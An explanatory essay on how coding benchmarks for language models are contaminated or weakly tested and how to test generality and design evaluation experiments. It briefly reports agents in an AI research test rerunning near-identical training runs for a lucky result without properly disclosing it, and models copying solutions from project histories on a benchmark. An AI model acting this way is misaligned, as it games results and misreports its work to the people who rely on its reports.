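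Wu and colleagues then took the best SWE-bench Verified entry for each of 15 models and removed the tasks whose fixes the model had probably seen. GPT-4's score fell by 42.5% of its original value, and the best 2025 entry's score fell by 5.2%.

This comparison can mislead because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but about 14% of what remains. The last column below corrects for this by giving the score each model would get on the remaining tasks if it did as well at each difficulty level as it did on the full set.

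| Model | All 500 tasks | Fix probably unseen | Expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is too large to be due to chance for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but chance could explain it for the two newer models.

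Training on a fix also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. On 30 tasks, all ten top entries failed even though the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of these cases, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

A tester can also compare a model's answers with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* did this and found that even passing solutions did not closely resemble the original code. That is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

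### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem first published after its training ended. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, mostly on LeetCode and AtCoder, and recorded each one's date. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff, as GPT-4 had in Hou and Ji's experiment.

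The fall in scores doesn't seem to be due to later problems being harder. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended before the first of these contests, so every problem was new to it, and its scores did not change drastically from month to month. The DeepSeek models' scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable, perhaps because less of AtCoder was in their training data. The monthly LeetCode figures are imprecise because each covers only about 18 problems, but a fall from 60% to almost nothing is far too large to be noise.

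Without a control like GPT-4 Turbo, a comparison between older and newer tasks is hard to interpret. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 similar tasks created after its release. Remembered solutions or harder new tasks could each explain much of that gap.

Even when a problem is recent, an agent may be able to look up the answer. The agent's copy of the project may include later history that contains the official fix. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The research group Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified, according to its page *SWE-bench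 Verified*.

*LiveCodeBench* also offers indirect evidence about whether models remember HumanEval solutions. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek assistant scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a version with more tests, but only 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Many fine-tuned open models showed a similar gap, while base models and commercial models such as GPT-4 did about equally well on both. This suggests GPT-4's high HumanEval score did not come mainly from memory.

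### Altered versions of known tasks

An altered version of a known task should be about as difficult as the original. A tester can disguise the task so that remembering the original helps less, or change what the program must do so that the remembered solution is wrong.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issue, renaming the project's files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converted the agent's commands back to the real names, so the official tests could still grade the result.

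| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

(The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.)

Rewording the issue alone lowered scores by at most two points, so the models relied much more on familiar code than on familiar descriptions. On one Django issue, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 in the disguised version, and submitted the same fix both times.

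But the new names might slow down even a programmer who had never seen Django, because `QuerySet` describes what the class does and `LedgerSuite` doesn't. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model solved only 19 of those tasks, and losing the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving just four or five fewer. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks and by 8% on the new ones, which suggests familiarity had been saving the model a lot of work.

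Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed tasks from MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a harder set of Python tasks. For each task, GPT-5 altered one piece of logic in the reference solution and adjusted the description to match, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. As a control, GPT-5 also reworded the original descriptions without changing the task. The table shows how much of their original score the models lost on average.

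| Version | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | 0% | 5% |
| Similar wording, changed task | 12% | 46% |

New wording therefore can't explain most of the loss. Greater difficulty probably can't either, because four programmers judged 91% of the changed MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the changed BigCodeBench tasks to be about as hard as the originals, and rated the rest easier about as often as harder.

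Zhang and colleagues caution that failing a changed task doesn't prove a model saw the original in training, because the model may just be bad at adapting. Their figures show little sign of wholesale copying. On BigCodeBench, the models' answers to changed tasks had an average similarity to the original solutions of only about 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tested, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Even among these, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant's score didn't drop on the changed MBPP+ tasks.

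### New tasks kept private

The strongest check is to write new problems and keep them private. HumanEval was such a test until OpenAI published it, so Codex's score of 28.8% can't have come from remembering the problems. However, Codex had surely seen problems very similar to many of them.

Private tests take a lot of work to write, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Anyone testing a hosted model also has to send the problems to the company that trains it. New problems can still have weak tests, as HumanEval shows.

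### Programs that pass but are wrong

One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT wrote a function that passed every HumanEval test, even though it sorted the elements and then put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked for such errors with a system called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote about 30 varied inputs for each problem, and a program made many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus ran each model's function on all the inputs and compared the outputs with those of a correct solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval.

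| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder, 15 billion parameters | 34.1% | 29.3% |

With stronger tests, GPT-4's score fell by 12 points, or 20 of the 164 problems. Phind-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT, so weak tests can change rankings as well as inflate scores. Li and Murr used the original tests to get their 85.73%. If those tests missed errors at the same rate for their version of GPT-4, its true score was about 74%.

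Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was meant to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

Tests for real software have the same weakness. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed passing patches as if deciding whether to accept them, and they would have rejected many. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Their standard is stricter than correctness because maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as style.

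Adding tests doesn't address contamination, because a correct memorized solution will pass them all. Testers have to deal with contamination and weak tests separately.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had problems with both remembered solutions and weak tests. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model received the issue and the code from before the fix, and had to write a patch. Hidden tests then checked that the bug was gone and that everything else still worked. Some tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

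SWE-bench Verified became the standard test for coding agents. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but rated the risk of contamination as high. Nearly half of the issues came from Django, half dated from 2020 or earlier, and an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them within an hour.

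In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

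OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the rate of flawed tasks in the whole test is lower. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still more than Brand and Denain's estimate.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks each model remembered. In the *Schrödinger's Code Repository* study, human experts found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for every model they questioned, and recall of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is safer because the higher one includes weaker signs, such as naming the right file, which a model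 can sometimes work out from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on tasks outside it.

The two flaws make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated name is nearly impossible for a model that only has the task description, but easy for one that remembers the original fix. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. We can't tell from the score whether newer models are good at guessing what a project's developers would have done or remember what they did.

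Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed", and OpenAI said that improvements on it no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development. That is probably true of differences between today's top scores, but it understates the progress behind the earlier rise in scores. The best models of 2025 still solved about 65% to 75% of the tasks whose fixes they had probably not seen, while GPT-4 solved 13%.

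OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but took this back on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. (Dan and colleagues' scaffold experiment used a corrected version.)

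### Recall and adaptation

Programmers also reuse methods they remember, such as binary search, and Zhang and colleagues point out that correct programs often share library calls, standard algorithms and boilerplate. On this view, a model that remembers thousands of methods and adapts them to new tasks is doing what a good programmer does.

Remembering a method such as binary search is compatible with programming ability because the method is useful on other tasks. The same reasoning doesn't apply to remembering details that help on only one task, such as the fact that a hidden test expects a parameter called `edit_only`.

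Tasks with familiar wording and changed logic are the best way to separate adaptation from recall. For example, a tester could change `generate_integers` to ask for odd digits instead of even ones. A model that keeps the original loop and changes the condition has adapted a known method, while one that still returns 2, 4, 6 and 8 has only recalled it. The tester also needs a reworded version of the original task, because a model that fails both may just be sensitive to wording.

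Zhang and colleagues used this approach to compare two kinds of further training. They calculated an index by multiplying the similarity of a model's answers to the old solutions by the share of its score that it lost on changed tasks. A model with a high index tends to stick to old solutions when they no longer work. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate reference solutions raised its score on the original BigCodeBench tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but also raised its index from 0.07 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning with rewards for working code raised the score to 26.8%, with an index of 0.08. The model trained by imitation had become less flexible in general, which could not be seen from its higher score on the original tasks. It had not memorised the solutions to the test tasks, because those tasks were not in the training set.

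Familiarity with a particular project is harder to classify. Wu and colleagues found that models produced exact code completions up to 60% more often in projects they had trained on. A programmer with ten years of Django experience would also have an advantage on Django issues, and employers would value it. A high score on Django issues is therefore useful evidence for a company that uses Django, even if part of the score comes from familiarity. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will do on private code it has never seen.

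## Testing whether the ability is general

A model that solves new, private Python exercises after one plain request can program, at least in the way that those exercises require. Its ability is general to the extent that it carries over to other kinds of task, other languages, other rules and larger projects. HumanEval hardly varies any of these, as its `generate_integers` problem shows:

| What can vary | In HumanEval | In a test of generality |
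|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Write the function from a description | Find the mistake in a faulty version, or write tests that would catch it |
| Language | Python | Write it in a language with little public code |
| Rules | Python's usual ones | Write it in a version of Python where lists count from one |
| Project size | A few lines | Add it to a project of thousands of files without breaking anything |

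A larger set of short Python functions would give a more precise measure of how well a model writes such functions, but no information about the last column.

Generality differs from strength. A beginner may manage simple tasks in six languages, while an expert may know only one. If a score falls when the task changes, the new task may be harder, or the model may have misunderstood the new rules. A good test of generality has to control for difficulty and for misunderstood rules.

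### GPT-4 in programming contests

GPT-4's results from 2023 show that a HumanEval score can be a poor guide to performance on other programming tests. The base model scored 67.0% on HumanEval. OpenAI also tested the post-trained model in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that rates entrants. Its rating was 392, below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

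The two sets of results come from different versions of GPT-4, but this probably doesn't explain the contrast, since later chat versions did better on HumanEval than the base model. Difficulty explains more of it, as GPT-4 solved 76% of the easy LeetCode problems, which is close to its HumanEval scores, but only 7% of the hard ones. Like HumanEval problems, contest problems require one short program that passes a set of tests, although the harder ones also require devising an algorithm. The contrast is therefore better evidence of weak programming by contest standards than of narrow skill.

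### Python that counts from one

An experimenter can test for narrowness by changing the rules of a task while keeping its difficulty about the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero, so item 1 of [5, 6, 7] is 5 in ThonPy and 6 in Python. They had models write ThonPy programs for HumanEval problems and work out what given programs would do.

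MATLAB and R also count from one, so the rule is not unusual. The prompt stated the rule, and a separate check tested the models on a much simpler task that used it, such as picking an item from a list. A model that passes the check but fails the main task probably understood the instruction but could not apply it throughout a program.

GPT-4 did substantially worse on every task under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that models of the time had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

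A drop can also come from small slips, which the simple check would hardly detect. Suppose a model applies the new rule correctly 97% of the time and a program refers to list items ten times. If the slips are independent, all ten references will be right only 74% of the time. Human programmers who switch between Python and R make such slips too, but they can usually find them by running the program, which the models in this experiment could not do.

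### The same problems in rare languages

Testing models in a rare language changes far more than one rule. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and tested five models on them in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

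In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than five problems, and every solved problem was in the easiest group. Adding three solved examples made almost no difference. The average score across the models and languages in Sharma and Chopra's results rose from 1.3% to 1.5%, although their text reports a gain of 0.8 percentage points, which is still tiny. GPT-5.4 had the best result under any form of prompting, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It had up to five tries and was given the output of each one.

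Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity. They counted about 685,000 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. But they acknowledge that the designers of these languages made them hard on purpose. An experienced programmer who had never seen Brainfuck would also struggle to write a sorting program in it without running any code. The fall from 100% to 11% therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and it doesn't show how well a model would do in a rare language that was easy to use.

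Results on such a language would be more informative. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models apparently learn a new language from a prompt more easily when it resembles one they know.

### What tools changed

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, leaving out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. An agent could run programs as often as it liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission it learned only how many of the six hidden tests had passed. Two models took part in both experiments:

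| Language | GPT-5.4, one answer | GPT-5.4, up to five tries | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, one answer | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost closed the gap with ordinary Python when it could use tools. The newer model alone had not closed it, since with one answer per problem GPT-5.4 did no better overall than o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

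Tools helped Kimi K2.5 much less than GPT-5.4, although the two models scored almost the same on LiveCodeBench, an ordinary programming test (83.9% and 84.1%). As agents in the esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. The models ran in different scaffolds, but GPT-5.4 did about as well in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when the researchers ran it in Kimi K2.5's. This is the clearest evidence here that a test in familiar languages can miss large differences in generality.

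The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck mostly by writing other programs to generate the code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, whereas anyone writing Brainfuck directly must remember what is in every cell.

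Sharma and colleagues call it metaprogramming when a model writes a program in another language to generate its Brainfuck code. When they banned this, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both models did nearly as well generating the code with JavaScript as with Python, and GPT-5.4 did equally well with Rust.

The agents' success partly reflects skill in Python, since they turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. But the Python program has to produce correct Brainfuck, and a model can't write one without working out what the Brainfuck commands do. Human programmers use the same approach, and the agents used it without being told to. The 79 out of 80 figure is the right measure of whether an agent can get work done in a strange language, while 29 is a better measure of how fluently the model writes the language itself. Even the 29 depended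 on being able to run the code.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. They gave them either written advice based on the strong agents' work or a library of helper code, without any solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
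| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini knew the strategy but could apply it only after someone else had built the tools. Their scores with the library of tools shouldn't count as evidence of generality, because the library supplied much of what the test was meant to measure. Haiku 4.5 could not use the tools it was given. It also stayed near the bottom however many times it was allowed to run its code, while Opus 4.6 improved with more runs.

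None of these languages was new to the models, which had probably seen at least some Brainfuck in training. A newly invented language is a stricter test, and the small model that learned the Manufactoria language needed hundreds of further training steps to do so. As an example of success in a specialised language, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it as code that a computer can check.

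### Larger projects and other kinds of work

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests agents on larger changes to real software. More than 20 developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether a change works and whether a maintainer would accept it. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

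Many requirements are unstated. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in another part, and a good engineer would fix both. HumanEval has no such cases because each prompt describes one self-contained function.

Compared with version 1.1 of the test, the new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The tasks come from more projects and include security fixes and work on speed. Here are some of the scores on both versions:

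| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5 kept about five sixths of its score, while Kimi K3 kept only two fifths. As with the esoteric languages, models that had looked similar performed very differently on a more demanding test. However, Cognition also raised its grading standards when it enlarged and varied the tasks, so these results can't show whether project size, variety or stricter grading hurt the weaker models most. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, so even the best model missed about half the available marks.

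The Remote Labor Index covers much more than software. Its 240 paid freelance projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. A typical project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. Progress has been very fast across many kinds of work, but not all of it is due to the model. By July, the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

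The index is good evidence that agents are becoming more general workers, but it is less direct evidence about programming, because a project with working code can still fail if its animation looks wrong. According to the same Chinese report, programming tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but this pattern broke down across the index's varied projects. That is a reason to test project size separately from the time a project takes.

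Research is another kind of task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which Epoch AI had agents invent a way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen this method. Each agent could use 3,000 hours of GPU time and had no internet access.

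Fable 5 achieved no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance, and neither disclosed this properly.

The agents could write and run the experiments, so their weak results suggest they lacked skills that ordinary coding tests don't measure, such as having a useful idea and judging honestly whether it worked. They also struggled to put a known idea into practice. Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training still didn't match it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. The test used only one invention, so a different one might have given different results.

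Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

All of these tests measure agents, so their scores also depend on the scaffold, the budget and the tools. They show that current systems can do a wide range of work, with success that varies greatly by type of task. They can't show how much of that work a model could do without its tools, and the results on esoteric languages suggest that for some tasks it might be very little.

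### Reading a model's internal activity

Test scores show whether a model can handle new programs, but not how it does so. A model that tracks what each line of a program does should be able to handle programs unlike those it has seen, whereas one that matches surface patterns may fail when those patterns change. Researchers can look inside the network for evidence of which method it uses.

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from those numbers, such as the current value of a variable. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many programs, records the numbers, and labels each record with the correct value. The probe learns a set of weights for each possible value and picks the value with the highest weighted sum. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe does much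 better than guessing on new programs, the numbers contain information about the variable.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token of programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example began with several pairs of grids showing the state before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. A probe could still read those intermediate states from the model's activations, and its accuracy rose as training went on.

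A sceptic could object that the probe, rather than the model, calculates the robot's position. The model's activity contains a record of the commands so far, such as "move, turn left, move", and the probe might have learned to follow them.

Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, so that, for example, "turn left" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". The text of the programs and the model's activity stayed the same, but the correct labels changed. They then trained new probes on the new labels. A probe that calculates everything from the list of commands should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The probes did clearly better with the original meanings, so the model's activity must have contained something about the effects of the commands as well as their names.

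This is a good answer to the objection, but it leaves another open. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. The experiment changed the labels but not the model's activity, so it can't show that the model *used* its information about the robot to choose the next command.

### Changing the activity to test a mechanism

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on the model. They studied variable binding, which means connecting a variable's name to its value. Their programs consisted of assignments such as these:

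```
a = 1
b = 7
c = a
d = b
e = c
```

To find the value of `e`, the model has to trace `e` to `c`, then to `a`, then to 1. The lines about `b` and `d` are distractions. The real programs were longer, with chains of up to four steps.

A 12-layer transformer with about 38 million parameters went through three stages when trained on this task. At first it predicted numbers at random. It then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, which works for some programs and fails for others. Finally it learned to follow the chains of assignments, and its answers became accurate.

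The interventions compare two runs of the model. Suppose the two programs differ only in their first line, which is `a = 1` in one and `a = 5` in the other. The researcher copies the activity at one token and one layer from the `a = 5` run into the `a = 1` run. If the model now answers 5, that activity was carrying the value. Repeating this at other tokens and layers shows the route the value takes through the network.

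Wu, Geiger and Millière found that the model used its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, as a kind of memory. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, passed values from one variable to the next. The model had no built-in memory for variables, so it had learned to do this in training.

### Judging the results as internal emergence

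Krakauer and colleagues count an ability as internally emergent only if a simple mechanism controls the behaviour and lets us predict it without knowing the network's individual parameters. Someone who knew only the mechanism should be able to predict the model's answers on new programs, including most of its mistakes. If they also needed a list of thousands of exceptions, the description of the mechanism would have failed.

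Jin and Rinard's result meets little of this standard. The robot's position is a simple description, and the probe read it more accurately as training progressed. But without an intervention on the model, we don't know whether the robot's position explains what the model wrote.

Variable binding comes much closer. The simple rule "follow the chain to a number" predicts the trained model's answers, the interventions changed those answers, and the mechanism was absent early in training. This can reasonably be called internal emergence for one small skill. The researchers trained the model for exactly this task, so it is not emergence without specific training. They also studied only one model size, so the result is not evidence of emergence with scale.

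Variable binding is only one of the skills that programming requires. A model that tracks variable assignments perfectly may still be unable to choose an algorithm or find a bug. Even if each skill had its own simple mechanism, the ability to program could involve so many mechanisms that a list of them would be no simpler than the network itself.

Both models were also tiny and learned from artificial programs in a single small language. This narrow training may have led them to a clean solution, whereas a frontier model learns from many languages and could mix exact mechanisms with shortcuts. The two can be hard to tell apart. In OthelloGPT, what first looked like a model of the board later looked more like a collection of rules of thumb. A frontier model may also track some of a program's state outside the network. The agents that succeeded in Brainfuck kept track of its memory cells in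 Python variables, where a probe of the model's activity wouldn't find them.

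## Designing one experiment and reading its result

A factorial experiment tests every combination of conditions, so it can measure both the effect of each condition and effects that depend on a combination, such as when a prompt helps large models but not small ones. Changing one condition at a time will miss effects that depend on a combination.

### A design for a small team

The team needs an open model family, so that it can download both the base and the post-trained versions.

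| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model size | Four sizes from one family |
| Training | Base, post-trained |
| Prompt | Plain, general, rich |
| Code execution | Off, on |
| Tasks | 200 old, 200 new |

The plain prompt contains only the task's description and function signature. The general prompt adds an output format, an instruction to reason and two unrelated solved problems. None of these additions gives information about the task. The rich prompt also adds help with the task itself, such as a closely related solved problem.

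With execution on, the model can run its program and revise it. With execution off, it gets the same number of tokens to revise its program but can't run it. The new tasks should be about as hard as the old ones and must have appeared after the models' training ended.

The first four factors make 48 combinations, so five attempts at each of the 400 tasks would take 96,000 runs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), a study by six university researchers, used 22,140. A team with less money could turn execution on only for the smallest and largest models, which would cut the total by a quarter.

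### What to settle before the first run

Before seeing any results, the team should write down its main comparisons, scoring rules, number of attempts, temperature and the smallest difference that would matter. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for this kind of preregistration.

Choosing the main comparisons early matters because 48 combinations form 1,128 pairs. Even if no condition had an effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 56 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a tester might prefer not to report.

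Choosing a rule in advance doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold for emergence beforehand, using made-up examples of smooth and sudden curves, but it could still miss large jumps. The team running the experiment should therefore create synthetic data containing the effects it hopes to detect and check that its analysis finds them.

Prompts need some trial and error, which should happen on tasks separate from the ones used for the reported result. Suppose the team tries 20 wordings on 100 tasks, and all of them have a true pass rate of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best wording will score about 59% on average, by luck alone. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It is official guidance from nine countries and the European Union, issued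 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final test. On HumanEval, this would leave only about 33 to 49 problems for the final test, too few to detect most differences. The guidance adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. For this experiment, 100 tuning tasks in addition to the 400 would be reasonable.

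Every model should also get the same elicitation effort, meaning the same tuning tasks and the same number of prompt wordings tried. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A team that tuned prompts carefully for its largest model and hardly at all for the others could therefore mistake the effect of that tuning for an effect of model size.

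The team can tune the prompt for each model, because a base model may need an unfinished file where an assistant needs a request. Tuning should change only the layout and keep the information the same for every model, and the team should freeze all the wording before the final test.

### An invented example

Here are some invented pass rates for a small and a large model:

| | Plain prompt | Rich prompt | Effect of the prompt |
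|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Large model | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Effect of the model | +30 points | +46 points | |

Averaged over the two prompts, the large model scores 38 points higher. Averaged over the two models, the rich prompt adds 12 points. The interaction is the difference between the two prompt effects, 20 − 4 = 16 points, which is also the difference between the two model effects. With an interaction this large, the average prompt effect of 12 points describes neither model well.

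An interaction can also come from the scale used to measure success. If a prompt doubles the odds of success for two models, one might rise from 5% to 9.5% and the other from 50% to 67%. Their gains differ by 12 percentage points, even though the prompt multiplied their odds equally. In the invented example, the rich prompt multiplies the small model's odds by about 1.3 and the large model's by 2.3, so the interaction appears in both percentage points and odds.

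The 16 points have two possible explanations. The large model may have an ability that the small model lacks and that the plain prompt didn't bring out, in which case the plain score of 50% underestimates what the large model can do by itself. Or the large model may be better at using the information in the rich prompt, which would mean that part of the 70% depends on help.

The general prompt separates these explanations because it contains no information about the task. If the large model scores 68% with it, nearly all of the gain came from better elicitation. If it scores 52%, nearly all came from the added information. The small model may not have understood that information. The team can check this by asking it simple questions about the solved example.

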